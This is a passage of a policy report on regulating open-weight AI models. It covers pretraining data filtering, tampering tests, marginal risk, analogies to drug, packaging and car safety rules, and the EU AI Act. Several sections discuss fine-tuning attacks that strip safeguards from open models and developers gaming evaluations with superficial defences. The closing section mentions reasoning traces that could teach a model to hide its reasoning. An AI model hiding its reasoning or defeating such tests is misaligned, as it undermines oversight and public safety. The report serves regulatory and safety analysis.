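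Developers have little incentive to filter their pretraining data. A company that filters pays for the work and may lose biologists as users, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never use the model. Customers can't easily tell whether a company has filtered its data, and competitors that skip filtering can release their models sooner.

One company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, point out that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 for more safety testing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a longer report by the same three writers, adds that Meta published its most advanced models that year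 with no public assessment against its own safety framework.

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four approaches to testing that account for the particular risks of open weights. It reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

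Some companies have nevertheless done more than anyone required. Moonshot removed hacking material from part of its training data. Tse and colleagues, in an account Z.AI co-authored, report that the company released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. So companies have some incentive to act voluntarily, particularly on hacking, where a scandal would quickly hurt them, but they can drop a voluntary practice as soon as a competitor gets ahead.

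Durability and the lack of a second chance are reasons for a rule that affects decisions before training. Weak incentives are a reason to make some rule binding, whatever its type. None of these arguments shows that the law should name filtering as the only acceptable method.

### The case against

Tse and colleagues regard filtering as one of the strongest defences available, but they also say that researchers have not established which training content produces which abilities. A legislature that listed subjects to remove from training data would therefore be partly guessing. It might remove useful biology and leave in material on the ordinary laboratory skills that make a model helpful to an attacker.

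Naming one technique in law could also block better ones. When data was badly labelled, GRAM, the method of removable modules, did better than filtering, but it requires the developer to train on virology before deleting what the model learned. A clause that said "filter virology out of the pretraining data" would make GRAM illegal.

Legal scholars have made a broader version of this objection. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* argues that regulators will almost surely never be able to tell firms exactly how to design and train their algorithms. In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) think "guardrails", or rules that fix particular methods or results, suit AI poorly because it varies and changes so much. *Regulating Multifunctionality* takes a similar view of models that can perform many functions and recommends management-based rules.

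That objection is strong against any attempt to regulate everything a general model might do, but weaker against a clause about biological weapons. The regulator would only be excluding a few subjects from training, not designing the whole process, and researchers already have proxy tests for at least some of the relevant knowledge. *Regulating Multifunctionality* is more persuasive where it warns that performance standards are hard to monitor and enforce, because the value of a tampering limit depends on the quality of the test used to check it.

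A rule that prescribes filtering can also lead to box-ticking. A company could run a simple word search, remove a few thousand documents and declare that it had filtered. Performance standards have a similar problem. The Regulatory Review's account of rule design notes that firms may meet an output requirement on paper while evading its spirit, and Casper and colleagues worry that poor tampering tests would encourage developers to game them with superficial safeguards. For instance, a developer could remove only the papers from which the test questions came and leave related material in the training data.

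Management-based rules are probably the most prone to box-ticking, because the firm writes the plan it is judged against. Coglianese and Lazer concede that "good management" is ambiguous and that regulators have to get involved at several stages of production. Coglianese and Nash, who are sympathetic to the approach, reviewed its use in environmental policy in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They concluded that such measures can do some good but are unlikely to be reliable enough for policy to depend mainly on them.

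Mueller (2026) would rely on voluntary consensus standards, which companies, researchers and others write together, and calls them the most promising "second-best" option where ideal governance is out of reach. A standards committee can revise a list of subjects or a tampering test without waiting for a legislature. But developers can ignore a voluntary standard, and the firms with the most expertise would have a large say in writing it. A statute could instead impose the duty and leave the technical detail to a standard that the committee updates, say, every year.

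### Marginal risk

A sensible rule would not require filtering the training data of every published model. To decide which models matter, many researchers use marginal risk, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines as the risk an open model adds beyond existing technologies, closed models or another relevant point of comparison. A model that only repeats what anyone can read on Wikipedia has almost no marginal risk, however alarming its answers sound.

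Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. For biological weapons, an assessor would first say who the attacker is, perhaps a novice with a little money, and how that person would use the model. The assessor would then estimate how much that person could already do with a search engine, and identify existing defences, such as companies that check orders for synthetic DNA. The remaining steps are to give evidence that the open model adds to the risk, estimate how easily society could strengthen its defences in response, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

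When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that six were incomplete. In their own preliminary assessments, they judged the marginal risk high for fake sexual images of real people, because image models ran on ordinary laptops and phones, could learn a particular person's face and were already causing harm. They judged it low for the automated search for software flaws, partly because they knew of no evidence that criminals were using open models for it. GLM-5.2's results in AISI's hacking tests show that this second judgement is out of date.

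For a rule about pretraining, the result depends heavily on the baseline. A leading open-weight model may add a good deal compared with a search engine, but it usually adds little compared with the best open-weight model already available, as OpenAI concluded about gpt-oss. Closed models are a third possible baseline. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed models since January 2026 by an average of eight points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so an open release adds no raw ability that closed models lack. But closed models come with monitoring and filters, so the fair comparison is with what an attacker can get from them despite those safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues rightly insist that assessors examine how good the safeguards are rather than assume that closed models are safe.

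Using the latest open models as the baseline is flawed because small permitted increases can add up. Suppose a rule permits any release scoring no more than three points above the best open-weight model already published. Ten releases in a row could each comply and together raise the available ability by thirty points. Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation and suggest that developers periodically review the total. Özcan and colleagues similarly call OpenAI's comparison with existing models a "moving target". A legislature could avoid the problem by fixing the baseline at a certain date or by combining the marginal test with an absolute limit.

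Marginal risk alone isn't enough to decide the policy. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risk and doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Marginal risk is most useful for identifying models to exempt from the rule. Cedar's model adds nothing to what a biology student can already find, so there is no case for making Cedar filter its pretraining data.

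### Proportional testing and the threshold for coverage

The same reasoning applies to tests, which cost money and take time. Paskov and colleagues argue that most existing evaluation practices were built for closed models and miss what changes when anyone can modify the weights. Proportional testing therefore means requiring less of small developers, but it also means that a powerful open-weight model needs tests that a closed model of equal ability might not, above all tests of what it can do after someone tampers with it.

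*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) sets out how to weigh what a test would reveal against the burden it imposes. Evaluators should begin with the least demanding methods, such as simple multiple-choice tests, and stop if the results rule out elevated risk. Before any testing, they can use early signs such as the contents of the training data and whether the developer plans to release the model openly. They should judge the burden relative to the developer's size and consider how far the developer caused it. For example, a company that leaves only one week for testing before a launch has little basis for calling a two-week test disproportionate.

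Inexpensive screening of open-weight models should include a short fine-tuning run as well as a test of the intact model. Birch's model scored 30 percent when intact, barely above guessing, so the intact test alone would have excused it at once. A short fine-tuning run would have taken very little compute and shown that the model's defences were shallow.

Tse and colleagues suggest basing the amount of evaluation on a model's distance from the frontier. A release that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit. One at about the same level would get standard tests, and one well below it would need only simplified evaluation. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since its developer can't monitor or ban users. This is sensible, although distance from the frontier is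 a poor measure of danger in itself. If the frontier advances far enough, a model well below it could still help someone make a weapon.

A rule about pretraining is also difficult to write because it must identify the models it covers before they exist. The developer knows the planned size, the planned computation and the training data, but not how the model will score on tests. Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, so calling a model "open-weight" indicates little about its risk. Size is also a crude guide, and they add that it has become a less reliable measure of ability. A threshold based on size would also miss small specialised models, such as the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained.

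The best available answer is a two-part threshold. The first part would apply the pretraining duty to general models whose planned computation exceeds a limit set high enough to exclude the Cedars, and to models of any size that make heavy use of specialised data on a listed subject. The second part, the tampering test, would decide after training whether the developer may publish. The test could still bar publication of a model planned to fall just under the first limit, so its developer would be wise to estimate the result in advance. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers forecast, before training, how dangerous the model would be with its safeguards removed.

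Developers often publish new versions of an old model, and retraining each one from scratch would make little sense. Tse and colleagues would instead require developers to repeat the affected tests whenever something important changes, such as the training data, the post-training method or the tools the model can use. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further post-training, so its developer would have to run new hacking tests but not repeat the pretraining.

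### Filtering as a safe harbour

A safe harbour provision treats a firm that takes a specified step as complying with a broader duty. Here the duty would be to meet the performance standard, and a developer that filtered to a published specification would count as meeting it. A developer could instead use another method and prove by testing that it works.

The Mercatus Center notes that firms can be confident of complying with a design standard once they have implemented the design, whereas performance standards bring uncertainty and problems of measurement. Certainty matters more than usual for pretraining because a developer may spend months and a lot of money before it can test the model. With a safe harbour, Alder would know how to comply before it started. A developer that used removable modules instead would not be breaking the law, and would only have to show that its published model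 resisted tampering well enough.

The safe harbour could become a requirement in practice, because lawyers will advise their clients to follow its specification. Researchers will then have less reason to develop alternatives, and the specification will go out of date. An absolute safe harbour would also protect a developer whose filter met the specification but barely worked.

A presumption would be better than an absolute protection. The clause might read: "A developer that has filtered the listed subjects to the published specification is presumed to meet the tampering limit, unless a test before release shows otherwise." If Alder's model unexpectedly scored 66, Alder could not publish it but would not be penalized for training it. The specification should set the minimum share of risky documents that filters must catch, cover a field broad enough that a model can't easily fill in what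 was removed, and expire after perhaps two years unless the regulator renews it on new evidence.

This arrangement suits biological weapons, where there is at least moderate evidence that filtering makes tampering harder. Offering it for hacking would be a mistake for now, because Moonshot's late filter left most of that ability in place.

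## Design rules in other industries

Regulators have dealt with tampering and misuse in other products for decades. In the United States, companies test medicine packages by having small children try to open them, painkillers by crushing and dissolving them, and cars by crashing them into walls. The European Union has begun to regulate the security of software, some of which is written by volunteers. The American rules are old enough for researchers to have studied their effects, some of which were unwelcome.

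### Child-resistant packaging

Under the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can require "special packaging" for medicines and household chemicals that might seriously harm a child. Such packaging must be significantly difficult for children under five to open but relatively easy for adults, according to the agency's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*. Under this performance standard, a company can use any cap as long as the package passes a test that the CPSC scripts almost word for word in *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015).

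The testers start with 50 children between 42 and 51 months old and seat them in pairs somewhere familiar, such as their nursery school. Each child gets a package and up to five minutes to open it. The children can talk, watch each other and bang the package on the floor. If either child hasn't opened theirs, the tester opens another package in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how. If the children haven't used their teeth, the tester tells them that they can. They then get five more minutes.

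To pass, a package must keep out at least 85 percent of the children for the first five minutes and at least 80 percent for the full ten. If the result is unclear, the testers add 50 more children at a time, up to 200 in total. The table gives the number of children who open the package, across all groups so far.

| Children tested | First 5 minutes: pass | First 5 minutes: fail | Full 10 minutes: pass | Full 10 minutes: fail |
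|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or fewer | 11 or more | 5 or fewer | 15 or more |
| 100 | 10 or fewer | 19 or more | 15 or fewer | 25 or more |
| 150 | 18 or fewer | 26 or more | 25 or fewer | 35 or more |
| 200 | 30 or fewer | 31 or more | 40 or fewer | 41 or more |

The limits for 200 children are 15 and 20 percent. The limit for the first group is much stricter, at 6 percent in the first five minutes, so a weak cap is unlikely to pass just because one group of children happened to be bad at opening it. Tests of AI safeguards need a similar precaution because the results of an attack can vary widely from run to run, as they did with the TAR defence.

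Two smaller details of the procedure would also suit open-weight models. Testers remove any tamper-resistant feature that isn't part of the child-resistant design, just as a fair test of a model would begin by deleting the filters on its requests and answers. And when pills are sealed individually, a child defeats the package only by getting into more than eight of them, or into enough to seriously harm a 25-pound child, whichever is fewer. A tampering test could likewise ignore recovered knowledge unless there is enough of it to help someone do harm.

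The package must also work for adults. A hundred people aged 50 to 70 get five minutes to open and close it, then one minute to do the same with an identical package, and at least 90 percent must succeed both times. Until the CPSC changed the rule in *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995), the test included only adults aged 18 to 45, which was a weakness because someone who can't manage a cap may leave it off. Companies arrange these tests, usually through specialist laboratories, and CPSC staff can run the same procedure.

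The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated in *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993) that the child-resistant packaging rule had saved the lives of about 700 children since the early 1970s, counting only aspirin and oral prescription medicines. According to a separate CPSC safety alert, the estimate accounts for the general fall in accidental deaths among children and for changes in how much of each product people used. In 1989, 55 children under five still died from medicines or household chemicals.

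The economist W. Kip Viscusi reached a much less favourable conclusion. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), he found that safety caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, and that the rate at which children swallowed painkillers of all kinds had risen alarmingly since 1972. He blamed parents who had become less careful with medicines because they trusted the caps. A fuller paper, *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, gives the example of parents who left caps off bottles. Viscusi thought parents also became less careful with related products that had no safety caps, and poisonings from those products increased.

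These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the CPSC counted deaths and Viscusi counted poisonings. A cap that only slows a child down might leave the number of poisonings about the same but make them less serious. The CPSC was also judging its own programme, and Viscusi was writing only about twelve years after the change he studied. Neither result is conclusive, but the lulling effect is a plausible danger for AI too. A developer that has filtered its pretraining data might spend less on testing, and a company that builds on the model might assume somebody else has dealt with safety.

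A four-year-old, however, is much easier to keep out than a competent attacker. Small children don't get help from experts or read about new methods, and a child who opens one bottle has not opened everyone else's. The CPSC's pass mark therefore makes sense, because a cap that keeps out 80 percent of children can prevent most of the poisonings that would otherwise occur. A model's safeguards would protect very little if they kept out only 80 percent of competent attackers, since any of the others could post the altered model for everyone to download.

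### How the FDA tests opioids for tamper resistance

Some opioid painkillers contain a large dose that the body is meant to absorb over many hours, and people who misuse them crush or dissolve the pills to get all of it at once. Drug companies have responded with abuse-deterrent formulations, which are harder to crush, turn to gel when wet, or contain a second substance that blocks the high.

*Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how companies should test opioids designed to deter abuse. The guidance isn't binding, and it concerns what a company must show before it can describe a product as abuse-deterrent on the label. The company runs the tests and the FDA reviews the results.

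Testing begins in the laboratory, where testers try to defeat the design and record how much effort it takes. They attack the pill with spoons, cutters and coffee grinders, heat and cool it, and try to extract the drug with solvents. The FDA suggests asking people who misuse opioids how they would tamper with the pill. Once an attack succeeds, the testers don't need to try anything more sophisticated. The agency later proposed a similar approach for generic versions, starting with gentle handling and moving to more destructive methods, according to Citeline's *Generic Abuse Deterrent Opioids*.

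Next, the company measures how quickly the drug enters the body after someone has tampered with the pill. It then gives volunteers the crushed new product and an ordinary version of the drug, and asks how much they like the effect on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. The new product passes the main comparison if the company can show with statistical confidence that

μ_C − μ_T > δ* × (μ_C − 50)

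Here μ_C is the average of the volunteers' highest ratings for the ordinary drug, and μ_T is the same average for the new one. The company chooses the fraction δ*, between 0 and 1, before the study begins. If the ordinary drug averages 90, it is 40 points above neutral. With a δ* of 0.25, the new drug must then average more than 10 points lower than the ordinary one, because 10 is a quarter of 40.

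The FDA's guidance does not fix δ*. The agency also declined to set a number for how far abuse must fall once a product is on sale, because the market keeps changing. It expects companies to compare a new product with those already available, using a similar product with proven abuse-deterrent properties if one exists, so the standard rises as designs improve. Marginal-risk tests for AI models, by contrast, tend to get easier to pass with each release of a capable model. A regulator could copy the FDA's approach by comparing a new model's tamper resistance with that of the best-protected model of similar ability.

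The FDA also warned in 2015 that blocking one route of abuse might push people towards a worse one. If a company makes a pill hard to snort but leaves it easy to inject, some users will start injecting and risk infectious diseases. The agency requires studies after release for every opioid whose label claims it deters abuse, because laboratory results can't show whether fewer people become addicted or die.

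### What happened after the OxyContin reformulation

The best-known test of the idea began in August 2010, when Purdue Pharma replaced the original OxyContin pills, one of the most widely abused prescription opioids in the United States, with a version that became gummy when crushed. Purdue stopped shipping the original pills on 5 August and began shipping only the new version four days later. The price did not change, and Purdue gave no public notice, so researchers had an unusually clear date from which to measure the effects.

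The new OxyContin pills were harder to abuse, and self-reported misuse of the drug fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014, according to *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018). But deaths from heroin, a cheap illegal opioid, more than tripled over the same years.

Other things were changing too, so Alpert and colleagues compared states. If the new pill had caused the rise, heroin deaths should have grown most where people had misused OxyContin most. Before 2010, heroin deaths had followed nearly the same trend in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. The trends diverged in the year after the reformulation. For each percentage point that the new pill cut from OxyContin misuse, heroin killed another 3.1 people per 100,000. Applied nationwide, that estimate would explain as much as 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths between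 2010 and 2013. Total overdose deaths did not fall.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar conclusion from monthly figures. They used a statistical method to find the month when each trend most likely changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. Seven other opioids that the government tracks showed no such downward turn that quarter, so a general crackdown is an unlikely explanation. Heroin deaths grew fastest in states where heroin was already well established and people used a lot of oxycodone, the active ingredient in OxyContin. Evans and colleagues estimate that for each opioid death the new pill prevented, there was one additional heroin death.

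The longer-term results were worse. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states to 2017 and found that those most exposed to the reformulation also had larger increases in deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid. They think the move to illegal suppliers helped those markets grow, which raised overdose deaths overall.

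Some researchers doubt that the new pill caused so much of the rise in heroin deaths. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence as limited and mixed, and cites studies in which people had begun switching to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also found a slight increase in heroin deaths from 2007, but point out that this doesn't explain the sudden change in 2010. The timing and the differences between states are convincing evidence that the reformulation contributed a good deal. Its exact share is much less certain, because the estimate applies differences between states to the whole country.

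In September 2020, an FDA advisory panel reviewed the evidence and voted 20 to 7 that the new pill had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting (The Hospitalist, 2020). Only two members thought that it had reduced opioid abuse overall, and only one that it had reduced overdoses. One of Purdue's own studies found that snorting and injecting of OxyContin had fallen by up to 52 percent among people assessed for drug problems. Another, based on the insurance claims of nearly 300,000 OxyContin patients and a larger comparison group, found no evidence that overdoses had changed. Members complained that they could not separate the new pill's effects from those of the crackdown on doctors who sold prescriptions and the growing supply of illegal opioids. The Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020) also describes this difficulty.

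The design worked as the laboratory tests suggested it would, but there is little sign that fewer people died. A tampering limit for AI models could likewise work as intended without reducing harm. Evaluators might show that every new model resists fine-tuning, but attackers could still get the same help from an older model or a search tool.

OxyContin's reformulation may have helped people who had not yet started misusing it. *Interventions to Reduce Opioid Use in Youth At-Risk and in Treatment*, a review of earlier research, reports that new misuse of OxyContin among people aged 12 to 21 fell by half between 2010 and 2012, although new misuse of other prescription opioids did not. Alpert told the American Economic Association that preventing new cases might bring benefits later, but total deaths showed little sign of this by 2017.

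### Who gains when a design becomes the standard

Purdue also had commercial reasons to change OxyContin. *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 80 internal documents that became public through lawsuits. The company first proposed an abuse-deterrent version to protect its patents and keep out a cheaper generic. After it won its case against the generic manufacturer in 2006, it slowed the work until 2009, when new regulation was approaching.

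The strategy succeeded in 2013, when the FDA decided that the original pill was no longer a suitable model for generic manufacturers to copy, which spared Purdue generic competition, according to Citeline's *OxyContin’s Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible*. Abuse-deterrent opioids have nevertheless remained a small part of the market, making up 2 percent of US opioid prescriptions in 2019. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb attributed their slow progress partly to their higher cost.

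Regulators should be suspicious when a company with a working product asks them to make its method compulsory, although none of this shows that the safer design was a sham. An AI developer with an excellent private filter would benefit from a law that required filters exactly like it, particularly if smaller competitors had to buy access to them. A performance standard gives such a company less to lobby for. In Canada, a proposal to make abuse-deterrent opioids compulsory faced a different objection. According to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, snorting, smoking and injecting pills played no part in most of the country's opioid deaths, so abuse-deterrent pills could not have prevented them.

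Substitution might do less damage with AI than it did with opioids, for two reasons. First, many OxyContin users were dependent on opioids and had a strong reason to find another supply within days, while a person with a passing interest in biological weapons may give up when the first attempt fails. Second, OxyContin users moved to something more dangerous, while someone who turns from a new filtered model to an old unfiltered one will usually get a less capable assistant.

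Continuing to use an old version would be easier with open-weight models than it was with Purdue's pills. Purdue could stop supplying the old pills, and the remaining stock ran out, but people can keep copying an old model after its developer stops distributing it.

### Motor vehicles and the airbag dispute

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 is a clear example of a law built on performance standards. Congress required the government to set minimum standards for vehicle performance that were practicable, met the need for safety and were stated in objective terms. A standard can, for example, limit the forces on a dummy's head and chest in a crash at a certain speed, and let the manufacturer decide how to engineer the vehicle to meet that limit.

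In the United States, carmakers test and certify their own vehicles and don't need government approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys some of the vehicles and tests them. If a car fails, the manufacturer must recall and repair that model. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of car before it is sold.

The hardest dispute under the Act concerned Standard 208, on protecting people inside a car during a crash. The Supreme Court recounted this history in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). At first, Standard 208 was a design standard that required seat belts in every car. Carmakers complied, but too few people wore the belts. In 1969 the government proposed requiring "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. While it prepared that rule, it let carmakers install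 a device that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress forbade any standard that required it.

A 1977 version of the standard required passive restraints but let carmakers choose between airbags and belts that closed automatically. NHTSA had expected both to be common. But by 1981, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and most of these belts would be easy to detach and leave detached. NHTSA decided that it could no longer count on the requirement to bring much benefit, and cancelled it. Insurance companies, including State Farm, sued.

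All nine justices agreed that the agency had acted unlawfully, because it had never considered simply requiring airbags. Five also held that it had dismissed detachable belts too quickly, since people who never get round to fastening an ordinary belt might not bother to detach an automatic one. More broadly, the Court held that an agency must explain why it is cancelling a rule as carefully as it would explain adopting one.

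Like refusal training, the detachable belt comes with the product and protects people who leave it in place, but anyone who dislikes it can quickly remove it. Carmakers chose it because the standard let them meet a requirement for automatic protection with a device that users could disconnect. A rule on open-weight models would encourage developers to make the same choice if it required testing only of unmodified models.

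*State Farm* also affects how a US agency could revise a rule about pretraining. Suppose the agency required filtering, and then found that developers were using weak filters with little effect. Under the Court's reasoning, it could not drop the requirement without considering whether to demand better filters. To add or remove filtered subjects, it would need evidence it could defend in court, so it would do well to collect test results from the beginning. The starting device also illustrates a political risk. If a filter made models noticeably worse for ordinary students and doctors, a legislature might abolish the whole scheme.

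Congress required airbags in new cars from the 1998 model year, nearly three decades after the first proposal for passive restraints. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017, so an earlier requirement would have saved more. Early airbags also show how a performance test can lead to harmful designs. Carmakers had to pass a 30-mile-an-hour crash test with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, but an airbag powerful enough to protect that dummy could kill a child or a small adult sitting close to it. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in minor crashes. The agency responded by allowing less powerful airbags, and later added tests with dummies that represented small women and children.

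An AI developer could similarly build too narrowly around a test. If evaluators always fine-tuned on the same papers and asked the same questions, a developer might protect the model against that attack but leave it weak against others, as happened with TAR. The remedy is to use several attacks and keep some of the test questions secret.

Protecting people in a car crash is a much simpler problem in one way than preventing misuse of an open-weight model, because people can search the model for weaknesses to exploit. Self-certification is also safer for cars. If NHTSA discovers a false claim after a car has gone on sale, the manufacturer can still repair most of the cars. A regulator that discovered a false claim about an open-weight model after its release would be too late, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Someone other than the developer may therefore need to check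 the most capable models before publication.

### Software and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to most software and hardware that can connect to a device or a network. Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks and account for them in its design, development and production. They must not sell it with known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit, and its default settings must be secure. They must also list its main software components, fix newly discovered faults and supply security updates, normally for at least five years.

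Most of these duties are management-based. The law requires security "appropriate" to the risks, and manufacturers decide what that means for their product, with the help of technical standards. They can assess most products themselves, but generally need an outside assessor for some more sensitive ones, such as firewalls. A manufacturer that breaches the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

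The Commission's first draft, from 2022, alarmed people who write open-source software. Many products contain code that volunteers publish for free, and these volunteers can't pay for an assessment or promise five years of updates. The draft exempted non-commercial open-source software, but foundations that support it feared that authorities might still treat them as manufacturers because companies used their code or gave them money.

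The final law assigns duties according to what each person or organisation does. Someone who contributes to a project, or publishes free software without trying to make money from it, has no duties as a manufacturer. A company that builds this software into a commercial product takes on all of a manufacturer's duties, including checking the components it uses. Organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use are "open-source software stewards", a category with lighter duties. A steward must adopt a security policy, cooperate with authorities and, where it is involved in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but authorities cannot fine it. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market becomes responsible as its manufacturer.

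The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet about whether the law makes software safer, or whether the lighter duties leave important projects unprotected.

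The biggest difference from open-weight models is that a company running insecure software is usually the victim of an attack, so it wants the update. Someone who misuses an open-weight model is the attacker and will ignore an update.

The Act's definition of free and open-source software would also cause problems if legislators copied it into a law about AI. The definition covers software whose source code is openly shared under a licence that lets everyone use, change and redistribute it freely. Many open-weight models would probably fall outside it, because their licences have conditions like Kimi K3's or because their code is private. The excluded models might include some from non-profit groups that the lighter duties ought to help.

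### Lessons for a rule on open-weight models

The packaging test works as law because "child-resistant" has a precise definition. A certain share of children of a certain age must fail to open the package in ten minutes, with one demonstration. A tampering limit needs the same precision. It should specify how much computing power evaluators can use, which documents they can train the model on, how skilled they should be and how many times they should repeat each attack.

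The demonstration halfway through the test is worth copying too. Evaluators could first attack a model with standard methods, then repeat the test using the best published attack and documents similar to those the developer removed. The first result would indicate how the model might fare against a novice, and the second how it might fare once somebody has shared instructions for a better attack. The abilities of four-year-olds stay about the same, but computing gets cheaper and attackers improve, so the regulator would have to review the permitted effort regularly.

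Before imposing a rule, a regulator should try to predict what people would use for each dangerous purpose if the new model refused to help or lacked the knowledge. Sometimes they would use the same model in another way. As the FDA's warning about snorting and injecting suggests, a filter that resists fine-tuning might lead attackers to supply the missing papers through a search tool, so the test should cover both methods. In other cases, they would use a different model, perhaps a foreign one outside the regulator's reach. The rule would then achieve little at first and more as new models surpassed the unfiltered ones, provided that other developers also filtered their data.

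This is also a reason to measure more than tamper resistance. Researchers could count opioid deaths, but attacks with biological weapons are too rare for that. A regulator would need indirect evidence, such as controlled trials that compare novices using the filtered model with novices using the best alternative available to them. If the two groups did equally well, the public would be no safer, even though the filter had made that model safer.

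The European treatment of volunteers suggests who should bear the duties. Only the developer that trains the original model, usually a large company, can filter its pretraining data. A student who fine-tunes that model to work in Welsh should not have to prove anything about its pretraining. But a company that trains a filtered model further on virology and publishes the result should have to repeat the tampering test, much as a firm that substantially modifies software takes on the manufacturer's duties.

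Non-profit groups that train their own models fall between the student and the company. A law could ask them for a written safety policy and cooperation with the regulator, as the Cyber Resilience Act does with stewards, and exempt them from fines for honest mistakes. The tampering limit should still apply if their model is capable enough to be covered, because a developer's non-profit status doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

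## What present laws, bills and voluntary frameworks ask

Most existing rules for advanced AI are management-based, meaning that developers have to write a safety plan, follow it and disclose some of their findings. Few of these rules treat open-weight models separately, and those that do sometimes set weaker requirements for them. Where the rules mention pretraining, they mostly require developers to describe it.

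### The EU AI Act and its open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53 exempts open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

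Some open-weight models won't qualify. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that require some commercial users to obtain a separate licence, as Kimi K3's does.

Developers of models that qualify for the exemption don't have to write the technical documentation, which would otherwise have to describe how they cleaned and filtered their training data. That description would be the most useful disclosure about safety measures during pretraining.

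The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate the number is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model uses 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the limit, although R1 was more capable than the Llama model. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it.

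Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act leaves the methods open. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the limit. Because companies plan their computing in advance, they can learn this before pretraining starts, so the Commission may hear about a model early enough to ask about its data. However, the developer doesn't need approval to begin training.

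The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and order a model's withdrawal from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Withdrawal is the weakest of these powers for open-weight models, because people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

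### How the EU's Code of Practice treats filtering

Developers can use a voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing it brings less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance by other means. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

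Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples, starting with "filtering and cleaning training data". Others include refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and withholding the weights at first. A signatory can choose any of these or another safeguard.

The Code's only example of data worth filtering is "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", meaning written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. Such text might teach a model to hide its reasoning, which is a habit rather than dangerous knowledge, and there is only weak evidence that filtering controls habits. A developer could still cite the measure as support for removing virology data, although the Code doesn't suggest doing so.

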